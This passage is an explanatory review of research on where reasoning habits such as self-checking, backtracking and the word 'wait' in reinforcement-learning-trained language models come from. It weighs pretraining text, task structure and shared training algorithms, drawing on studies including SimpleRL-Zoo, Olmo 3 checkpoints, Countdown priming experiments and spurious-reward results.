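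*Open-Reasoner-Zero* also reused R1-Zero's prompt template almost unchanged. In this template, an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. Although the template doesn't ask for checking, its wording may steer a base model towards the kinds of document in which people think aloud.

### How much are ten related runs worth?

Statisticians meet the same problem when they survey pupils from one school class, whose answers tend to resemble each other. If each of $n$ results has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, their average has variance $\sigma^2[1 + (n-1)r]/n$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance of an average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent results, gives

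$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

The denominator is called the design effect. Ten runs count as about 1.2 independent runs (10/8.2) if $r = 0.8$, and about 3.6 (10/2.8) if $r = 0.2$. These values of $r$ are illustrative, not estimates.

Adding runs of the same kind helps little. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/r$, so at $r = 0.8$ even a thousand runs count as no more than 1.25 independent runs. Going from ten related runs to twenty raises the effective number by less than 0.02. Adding one run with unrelated ancestry would raise it by 1, if the average weighted that run properly.

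Estimating $r$ for real training runs would require several groups of runs with different ancestors, because runs that all start from Qwen2.5 don't show the effect of a different starting model. The value of $r$ would probably also depend on the behaviour. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B both checked often from the start, but Mistral's 7-billion and 24-billion-parameter models ended up far apart, so a shared developer does not guarantee a high correlation.

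### Parallel and convergent evolution

Biologists distinguish two ways that separate populations come to resemble each other. In parallel evolution, similar ancestors change in similar ways. After the last ice age, small fish called sticklebacks moved from the sea into many northern lakes, and in lake after lake they lost most of their bony armour. Much of this change came from one gene variant that was already present, though rare, in the marine fish. In convergent evolution, different ancestors arrive at similar results. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina, but their last common ancestor had at most a simple light-sensitive organ.

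If ten zero-RL runs on Qwen2.5 all came to check their work more, that would be a case of parallel evolution. A habit that becomes more common in run after run is probably useful for earning the reward, just as a genetic variant that becomes common in one lake after another is probably useful in lakes. The similarity would still be evidence about the training problems, but it wouldn't explain where the habit came from. Where a habit was common at the start and barely changed, as in the larger Qwen models, the resemblance is inherited.

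The increases that SimpleRL-Zoo found in models from Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek are closer to convergence, because the three companies had pretrained their models separately. But all three trained on human writing, much of it probably the same, so this is not a pure case. The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates are a similar intermediate case in biology, because some of the same ancient genes help both to develop. A purer case of convergence would need a learner that had never seen people reason.

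### Three explanations and what they predict

Three explanations could account for the similarity. The task-structure explanation is that, given the problems and their rewards, any solver, human or machine, succeeds more often by checking and backtracking. The human-prior explanation is that models learn these habits from human writing before reinforcement learning begins. The shared-method explanation is that the habits come from training methods that laboratories share, such as an algorithm that favours long responses whether or not they are right.

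A simple model shows how the three fit together. Let $p$ be the share of a model's responses that contain some habit, such as checking. Let $s_1$ be the success rate of responses with the habit, and $s_0$ the success rate of those without it. Finally, let $b$ be any extra credit that the training gives to responses with the habit for reasons other than correctness. The average reward is then $p(s_1 + b) + (1-p)s_0$, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of the habit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, is

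$$p(1-p)\left[(s_1 - s_0) + b\right].$$

This slope measures how strongly training makes the habit more or less common. The human prior sets the starting value of $p$, task structure affects $s_1 - s_0$, and the training method can contribute through $b$. With $b = 0$, if the habit appears in 5% of responses and raises success by 20 percentage points, the slope is 0.0095. If it appears in half of them, the slope is 0.05, about five times as large. If it never appears, the slope is zero, however useful the habit would be. The model is crude, since it treats a response as either having the habit or not, but it shows why the explanations predict different results when one factor changes and the others stay fixed.

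| Explanation | Only the starting model changes | Only the task changes | Only the algorithm changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task structure | The same habits grow in any model that sometimes shows them and can carry them out | Habits grow where they raise success and not elsewhere | The same habits grow, perhaps at a different speed |
| Human prior | Habits and phrasing follow the pretraining text | The same habits and phrasing persist, even where they are useless | Little changes |
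| Shared training method | The same changes appear in every model | The same changes appear on every task, even where they do not help | The changes shrink or disappear |

Changing the starting model is the most common of these tests, but its results are hard to interpret. A new base model changes $p$, and it may also change $s_1$, because checking raises success only if the model can check correctly. A weak model that recalculates a sum and gets it wrong again gains nothing. So when a base model fails to develop checking, its pretraining text may have contained too little of it, or the model may have been too weak to benefit. In either case, the problems might still favour checking. If checking grew in every base model, either the task structure or the shared method could explain it, and only changing the task or the algorithm could separate the two explanations.

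A comparison of training algorithms can mistake poor tuning for a difference between the algorithms. *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on MATH problems, using a 16-billion-parameter coding model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the default value of one setting, but almost as well after the team adjusted it. The usual drift penalty in PPO may also limit the length of responses, while *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) finds that GRPO itself tends to lengthen them. The shared-method explanation is therefore most plausible for response length. It is less plausible for a habit such as substituting an answer back into an equation, because neither algorithm gives that habit any special credit.

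Changing the task best separates the effects of task structure from those of the human prior, provided the change is large enough. Moving from MATH to AIME changes the difficulty but keeps the short answers that a model can check. A better comparison would train a model separately on problems where checking is easy and informative and on problems where checking is impossible or a second answer is rarely better than the first. If the model writes "wait, let me check" equally often on both kinds, the phrase probably comes from its pretraining text.

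### Where human checking comes from

Task structure and the human prior may be parts of the same explanation. People also make mistakes on these kinds of problem, so they learned to check their work. A pupil who substitutes a solution back into an equation loses fewer marks. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction twice, so many slips show up when the totals disagree. People then wrote textbooks, forum posts and manuals that describe or display these habits, and laboratories trained models on that text. The models would then pick up the habits from human writing, which contains them because the problems made them useful to people. In the formula, $p$ tends to be high for habits that have a large $s_1 - s_0$ for people.

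Pretraining text only loosely reflects how people solve problems, because people do not write down everything they do. DeepSeek remarks that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and verification. Textbooks print the approach that worked and omit the ones that failed, so checking and backtracking are probably rarer in the text than in people's actual work. If reinforcement learning makes a habit far more common than it is in the pretraining text, the text alone cannot explain the increase, and either the problems or the training method must have contributed.

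People also have habits that suit their own weaknesses or the people around them. They reread a line because they were tired when they wrote it, or joke about a mistake because someone else will see it. Neither reason applies to a program rewarded only for its final answer. The phrase "brain fart" in Ring-Zero's working is most likely a habit of this kind, inherited from people. Testing a root in the original equation, however, catches a wrong answer whether a person or a program produced it.

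## Were the behaviours present before reinforcement learning began?

If models pick up the habit of checking their work from human writing, a base model should show it at least occasionally before anyone rewards it for correct answers. Researchers can test this without any training by giving a base model questions and reading its answers. Within three weeks of DeepSeek's report, Sea AI Lab gave 500 MATH questions to base models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Microsoft. It sampled eight answers to each question at each of ten levels of randomness and searched them for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". Of the models it lists, only Llama-3.1-8B used none of these phrases, and the Qwen2.5 models used them most.

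The lab also gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the problem that Zeng and colleagues had used to illustrate self-reflection after training. The base model already corrected itself, so that particular output from Zeng and colleagues was not evidence that reinforcement learning had produced the behaviour.

Much of this reflection did not help. In some answers Qwen2.5-Math-7B confirmed a correct result or repaired a wrong one, but in others it replaced a correct 12 with an incorrect 4, or kept reconsidering without reaching an answer. The lab calls the last two kinds superficial self-reflection and suggests that reinforcement learning turns it into effective reflection. It also found that most of the reflective phrases from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B appeared in wrong answers. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model solved only about a third of such problems with the same prompt, so most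 of its text would have been in wrong answers anyway.

The Qwen experiments did not test DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, by members of the same lab, ran that model on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt template and found what it calls a decent amount of self-reflection. In one answer, the model writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows of Pascal's triangle. In another, "Aha!" introduces an idea but doesn't correct anything.

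It is harder to say how common reflection was, because the researchers counted a question if at least one of its eight answers contained it. A habit found in 2% of answers would show up on about 15% of questions. They counted an answer as reflective only if both a keyword search and a model judge detected reflection, since each made mistakes alone. One false match was an instruction to increase a number "and check again". They also left "wait" off the keyword list because it produced too many false matches, so their count can't be compared with DeepSeek's report that "wait" was nearly absent early in R1-Zero's training. They found that R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model.

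The preferred phrases differed between model families. Qwen2.5 models wrote "re-evaluate" and "verify again", phrases the DeepSeek models never used, and Llama models favoured "think again". The researchers suspect that differences in pretraining data explain this.

### Planted errors during pretraining

One drawback of counting spontaneous reflections is that a model that makes few mistakes has little to reconsider. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, avoids this problem by supplying the mistakes. The researchers took correct worked solutions, had a stronger model introduce small errors that led to a wrong answer, and added "Wait," at the end. They then let a partly trained base model continue the text. In a second version, they used the model's own wrong solutions, choosing only questions that every checkpoint of that model size had answered incorrectly.

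They tested 40 checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 2, the Allen Institute's previous family of open models, on six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. The model recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, and from an error of its own in 154.

Those totals set a very low bar, since one success was enough and several of the problem sets contain thousands of items. The researchers also count any correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error and may simply have solved the problem afresh. Their measure of explicit reflection, which records how often the continuation acknowledges a mistake, is more informative. DeepSeek-V3 judged the continuations. At least 95% of the cases it flagged were real, but it missed between 25% and 40% of the real cases.

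Explicit reflection became more common as pretraining went on. Its correlation with the logarithm of computing power ranged from 0.49 to 0.88 across the problem sets, for both planted errors and the models' own. For the models' own errors, accuracy rose less reliably, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.69. Checkpoints evidently became more likely to write that something was wrong before they became able to correct it. A 7-billion-parameter model already acknowledged planted errors in several subjects after 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its eventual pretraining.

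The word "Wait," did some of the work, and the researchers measured how much. They compared it with no prompt at all and with the blunter "Wait, I made a mistake". On grade-school word problems, accuracy after "Wait," closely followed

$$a_{\text{wait}} = e\,a_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,a_{\text{none}},$$

where $e$ is how often the model goes on to acknowledge an error, $a_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when the text announces a mistake, and $a_{\text{none}}$ is its accuracy with no prompt and no acknowledgement. If, for illustration, these were 0.4, 50% and 10%, accuracy after "Wait," would be 26%. So the word helped to the extent that it led the model to acknowledge an error.

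In the main experiments, though, the researchers wrote that word themselves. The results show that a base model can continue a reconsideration someone else has started, but a model working alone also has to start one.

### Abilities that a base model rarely uses

*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters reflected in only 0.6% of its answers to MATH problems. When the researchers gave the model the openings of solutions by a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, cut off just before the word "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. These openings are full of R1's mannerisms, so some of the increase may be mimicry. Still, the base model had not been trained on those solutions, so it must have learned in pretraining that reconsideration often follows text of this kind.

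Other researchers have looked for backtracking inside the network. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, known as a steering vector, can push the model's output towards a particular behaviour. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) built such a vector for backtracking. They collected reasoning traces, had GPT-4o mark the sentences that backtrack, and ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B over the same text. Then they averaged the model's activations over a few tokens shortly before each marked sentence and subtracted the average over the full traces.

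When Ward and colleagues added this vector to the activations of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base Llama model on R1's output, the model produced "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding it to the base model did not have this effect. Random noise and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step had much weaker effects on the fine-tuned model, and the vector does not work by directly making the word "wait" more likely. They conclude that the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and that fine-tuning trains the model to backtrack in response.

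It is still unclear what the vector represents. Ward and colleagues say in their own summary that they investigated whether it represents uncertainty and could not tell. The pattern also appeared in much of the text where no backtracking followed, and was absent in some places where backtracking did follow. They studied only one pair of models, and the reasoning model in that pair had learned by imitating R1, so the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning uses the base model's activations in the same way.

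Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models fine-tuned on R1's traces. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 categories, and for each category found a vector that pushes the base model towards it. The base model then solved problems, and wherever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, they used the trained model's activations to select which vector to apply. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models, although it steered only 5–12% of the tokens. For four models fine-tuned on R1's traces, it recovered 11% of the gap.

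Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while fine-tuning on traces adds new ones. The contrast is large, but "when" includes a lot of information here, because the trained model has to run alongside the base model in the hybrid and identify every point where the base model is about to diverge from it. All four models trained by reinforcement learning also come from one project, *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, so the 76% may not hold for other training recipes.

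### Where "wait" comes from

A base model's occasional reflections leave open how a trained model comes to write "wait" several times on a page. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced that one word through 120 released or final models and, where developers had published them, through checkpoints from earlier in training. They sampled answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and counted "wait" in all its spellings per 1,000 tokens. Below 0.05 they treated it as near-absent. Some of their results:

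| Model | Training step | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL from Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on R1's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's Mistral-Small-24B | Zero-RL | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
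| Olmo 3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The first two rows start from the same base model and end at nearly the same accuracy, but only the model that imitated R1 writes "wait". (The base model's own score differs between the rows because the prompt differs, so part of Open-Reasoner-Zero's gain is a matter of getting used to its template.)

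Open-Reasoner-Zero is typical. Kou and colleagues found 18 zero-RL runs that met their conditions for a fair test and started from a base model that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed nearly absent. In the team's own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it.

The 18 runs are not very varied, since 17 started from a Qwen model and the other from Mistral-Small-24B. The team also excluded runs where its own tests gave less than half of the published accuracy or where too many answers hit the length limit. This removed SimpleRL-Zoo's Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B runs. The team added the rule after seeing poor scores from the first non-Qwen models, but before retesting them. Without the rule, the result holds in 22 of 23 runs, so the exclusions did not create it.

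Fine-tuning on reasoning traces usually introduced the word "wait". Of 14 models that did not use it before this training, 13 used it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens afterwards. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opens its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

Olmo 3 can be studied more closely because the Allen Institute published checkpoints from every stage of its training. Through the main part of pretraining, "wait" never appeared more than 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The institute added reasoning traces to the mid-training data, and after that stage the word appeared 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens. Nearly nine in ten of those uses came at the start of a sentence. The timing suggests that the traces caused the increase, but mid-training changed the rest of the data too. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they can link the increase only to a stage of training, not to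 particular documents.

Other recent base models also write "wait" before any reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B does so about as often as Olmo 3, and all four Qwen3.5 base models that the team tested write it 0.93 to 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens. A zero-RL run on one of these models therefore cannot show that reinforcement learning introduced the word.

### The exception

Of the 18 models, only the one from General-Reasoner, a 2025 zero-RL project, picked up "wait". Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had written the word once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it about 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." That is roughly a hundredfold increase, although the base model's rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single occurrence. The trained model's rate varied between 0.14 and 0.37 under different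 sampling settings, but the increase remained.

Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model, because Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 partly on extra reasoning and synthetic data, though they can't confirm that this data included reasoning traces. A run using the same recipe on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base ended at 0.04, just below their threshold, and their own run from Qwen3-4B-Base rose briefly to 0.08 before falling to 0.03. So neither the base model nor the recipe seems to have been enough alone.

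R1-Zero, the best-known reinforcement learning run, might be a second exception, because DeepSeek reported a rise in its use of "wait". Sea AI Lab's sample shows that its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, could produce the word. But R1-Zero is far larger than the models in the 18 runs, which have at most 32 billion parameters, and nobody in this literature has measured how often DeepSeek-V3-Base produces the word, as Kou and colleagues did for the other base models. If its rate was as low as Qwen3-4B-Base's, reinforcement learning made a very rare word common in R1-Zero.

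### A word that reinforcement learning erased

If a base model already writes "wait", training can make it do so more or less often. In the released Olmo 3 RL-Zero run, the rate rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to 17 and ended near 12. MiMo's rose from 4.95 to 6.62. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same Olmo 3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO and no drift penalty, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. At the same step, the released run's rate was 1.58 times its starting value. Both runs used the same base model and kind of problem, so the difference must come from the details of the training.

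The team also deliberately trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not occur once in more than three million tokens of output. The team had predicted that reinforcement learning would make it more common.

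The word "wait" also almost disappeared during training when the team raised the limit on answer length from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens and counted only answers that finished. It fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01. The team ran this second experiment because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had reached the original limit and received no reward, so training might have removed "wait" simply by favouring shorter answers.

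This shows that GRPO does not favour "wait" for its own sake, which counts against one version of the shared-method explanation. It is weaker evidence about whether GRPO favours reconsideration. In a parallel experiment, the team used the same solutions with "Next," in place of "Wait,". If the two words are interchangeable, many of the planted ones probably did not introduce real reconsideration, so there was no reason for them to survive training. In Olmo 3, by contrast, "wait" had come with longer reasoning traces, where it often did introduce reconsideration.

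### What the word signals

Kou and colleagues tested this by planting errors. For each problem, they prepared two partial solutions, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error, and had Olmo 3 continue both. They counted a "wait" in the model's next two sentences as a hit if the partial solution contained the error and as a false alarm if it didn't.

| Olmo 3 7B | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
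|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After RL-Zero | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two reasons why an alarm might go off more often. With HR for the hit rate, FA for the false-alarm rate, and $z$ for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve,

$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FA}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FA})\right].$$

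Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the model's use of "wait" distinguishes errors from correct steps. The criterion, $c$, measures how strongly the model is biased against writing the word at all. During RL-Zero, $d'$ rose from 0.77 to 1.29 and $c$ fell from 0.46 to 0.01, so the model wrote "wait" more readily in general and also became better at placing it after real errors. This contradicted the team's expectation that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common.

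Before any reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 was already more than twice as likely to write "wait" after an error as after a correct step. It had therefore gained some ability to detect errors along with the word, though the test covers only arithmetic errors in text the researchers supplied.

Even after training, a single "wait" is weak evidence of a mistake. If one step in ten were wrong, about 24% of the trained model's uses of the word would follow an error, compared with 21% of the base model's. In one solution, the trained model used "wait" 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The base model used it 10 times in a solution of similar length to the same problem.

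### Counting the act instead of the word

The main limit of this history is that it tracks a word rather than the act of reconsidering. Kou and colleagues tried to count the act, defining a revision as a sentence that changes an earlier value, contradicts an earlier statement or restarts a derivation. They took 60 sentences from Olmo 3's base model and a late checkpoint of RL-Zero. Ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on a label for each sentence without knowing which model had written it.

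| Share of sentences that revise | Base model | Late in RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b as judge | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as judge | 26.0% | 12.9% |

The percentages are weighted to account for how the team chose the sentences. One model judge's labels, like the annotators', showed that revision had become much more common. The other judge's labels showed that it had halved, because that judge marked revisions in the base model's text that the annotators did not. Its agreement with the annotators on individual sentences was still respectable, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge can label most sentences correctly and still show the opposite trend if its errors are mainly in one model's text.

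The human labels also complicate the paper's title. Olmo 3 inherited the word from its training data, but its base model hardly ever revised anything. By this count, revision became about twelve times as common during reinforcement learning, while the word became three or four times as common. Sixty sentences are too few to measure the increase in revision precisely, and the interval for the figure after reinforcement learning runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. But they suggest that reinforcement learning can greatly increase a behaviour even when its usual marker came from the training data.

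Labels and word counts also disagree about Mistral-Small-24B after training. In SimpleRL-Zoo, GPT-4o's labels showed a sharp rise in the model's checking and backtracking. But in Kou and colleagues' samples from the same trained model, "wait" appeared only seven times in 1.5 million tokens, and the few genuine uses all came after the final answer. If GPT-4o was right, the model learned to check and backtrack without using the word, and counting "wait" misses the change. Kou and colleagues found that their weaker judge over-counted revisions in the base model, but that error would not explain the rise here, because it would hide an increase and GPT-4o found almost no revisions in the base model. GPT-4o could still have over-counted in the longer answers after training, and Kou and colleagues did not test this possibility. Human labels for the model's answers before and after training would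 show whether its behaviour changed or GPT-4o over-counted.

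## What happens when the starting model changes and the task stays the same?

A base model that sometimes checks its work may respond well to reinforcement learning because of that habit. Or something else, such as better mathematical text in pretraining, may cause both the habit and the success. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by keeping the problems, the reward and the algorithm fixed while changing what the model has learned before reinforcement learning.

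*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the same puzzle, Countdown. The player combines a set of numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For instance, a player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The puzzle requires search but very little mathematical knowledge. Both models started with similarly low scores and trained for 250 steps using PPO. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

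GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses for four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining, which means working back from the target (for example, trying to reach 75 by looking for a number that divides it). Before training, Qwen showed more of all four than Llama did. As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout. Greater size did not fully close the gap, since even a Llama base model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked.

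### Giving the weaker learner the habits

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides these four behaviours, so comparing them is not enough to identify the cause. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, and briefly fine-tuned each model on them, a step they call priming. They then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Once primed with solutions that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.

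Two controls tested whether the extra length alone was enough. One used examples with an empty chain of thought, and the other used chains of the usual length filled with placeholder tokens. Llama ended at 30–35% with either, about where it had ended without priming. Priming with empty chains also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

The most informative variant used only solutions that reached a wrong answer but still showed the right habits. Llama did as well after these as after correct solutions, so it had not simply learned from Claude how to get Countdown puzzles right. (The wrong solutions presumably still contained plenty of sound arithmetic and a usable layout for a search, so "wrong" applies to the answer more than to the working.)

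The priming results also show that Llama was not simply too weak to benefit from checking, since a small amount of fine-tuning made checking useful.

When the examples displayed all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened backward chaining and subgoal setting. But backward chaining and subgoal setting each survived when the examples paired them with backtracking alone. A behaviour's value evidently depends on which other behaviours the model can use instead. The planted behaviours fared better than the planted "wait" in Kou and colleagues' experiment, which training erased.

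Priming on Countdown solutions is a narrow intervention, so the team also changed the pretraining text. They classified 200,000 documents from mathematical web collections and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent even there. They then used one collection, OpenWebMath, to build two sets of 8.3 million tokens, one rich in the four behaviours and one nearly free of them, and continued Llama's pretraining on each. Under reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen after pretraining on the rich set but improved little after pretraining on the other.

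A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had chosen the documents and rewritten them all as questions, thoughts and answers. Because it rewrote both sets, Qwen's general style can't explain the difference between them. But the rewriting may have made the checking more explicit than it was in the original web pages, so the experiment doesn't show that Llama would have learned as much from those pages.

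### One format takes over

Only Alibaba knows what data Qwen was pretrained on. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining 150-million- and 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on public data. They combined general mathematical text with up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable style. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, each with its own conventions, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in prose. The team then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems and tracked which style each model used.

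One style nearly always replaced the others. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM code during its first pass through the problems, and most of its gain in accuracy came at the same time. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved some prose answers and prevented that fall, while reducing single-attempt accuracy only a little. GRPO led to the same switch as PPO, though less stably.

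The style that came to dominate depended on the model's size. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same mixture, ended up answering in natural language, although that was its rarest style at the start and TinyGSM code was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in natural language, whereas a small one relies on simpler, more predictable code.

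Training did not always favor the more accurate style at a fixed model size either. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and training moved it to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. When the team doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with a similar split and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but training moved the model to OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy dropped.

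Some of the habits that spread were useless. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM initially mixed two kinds of quotation marks around the notes in its code, but came to use one kind consistently. The choice cannot affect the answer, so it probably spread because it appeared in successful solutions.

Each run therefore narrowed to a single style, which varied from run to run. Two laboratories with similar data and models of similar size could end up with similar-looking reasoning even if the problems did not require it. However, the experiment concerns formats, which are easier to exchange than habits such as checking, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often their models checked their work.

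### Random rewards and a biased algorithm

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model already does, the reward might not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
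| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Some of these are less strange than they look. The wrong answers were ones the model itself often gave, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to correct, so the reward may have favoured mostly sound working. That explanation doesn't apply to a coin flip. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty reward checks, gives the standard result that a checker which randomly accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$ scales the learning signal by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. For a coin flip, this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the model should only drift.

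Llama and OLMo models given the same spurious rewards mostly stayed flat or got worse. Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to a habit they call code reasoning, in which a model writes a Python program and then predicts its output, with no computer to run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training, and was right in 60.9% of those answers compared with 28.0% of the rest. Under random rewards the share rose to 95.6%. If each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, the shift alone would have raised the score to

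$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5\%,$$

a gain of about 10 points, or nearly half of the 21.4. That estimate assumes that code helps equally on the problems where the model had not been using it. Shao and colleagues' own breakdown, averaged over the rewards, attributes 58% of the gain to problems on which the model switched from prose to code.

Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin its answers with a statement that it would use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

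Random rewards can favour code, which the revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes to GRPO's clipping. Clipping limits how much credit the algorithm gives for changing a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, random rewards raise the probability as often as they lower it within that range, and the changes cancel out. Above the range, the algorithm ignores further increases but still applies decreases, and below it the reverse holds. Most tokens are therefore pulled back towards their starting probabilities.

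Tokens that are already very likely are an exception, because on average they become even likelier. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives the example of a token with a starting probability of 0.85, which would have to reach an impossible 1.02 to leave the band at the top. It can leave only at the bottom, where the correction is upwards. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model over 650 steps, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

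This is the best evidence so far that a shared algorithm can promote a habit whether or not it earns reward. But the algorithm's bias favours habits that are already common in a model, and those differ between models. The bias would make models with the same starting habits more alike, and could push models with different starting habits further apart.

### How much of it was memory

*Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests that the same gains might reflect memory rather than reasoning. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the rest in 3.8% of cases and answered 2.4% correctly. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Qwen had evidently seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining, and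 random rewards might have helped it retrieve the answers it remembered.

To test that, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination explains the effect.

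Memorisation probably explains part of the result. But the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. Their answers are long decimals, the reward gives partial credit, and the model gives its next token a lower probability, typically near 0.5 on the longer problems. The researchers point out that clipping has almost no net effect at that level. Random rewards should therefore fail on these problems whether the common tokens in MATH-500 answers come from memory or from a well-practised method.

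Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, an exam written after the models' training data ended, are also mixed. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Much of the apparent gain on older tests may also come from formatting. Qwen's base models score far better without the chat template that many evaluations add to the question, and training partly just restores that higher score.

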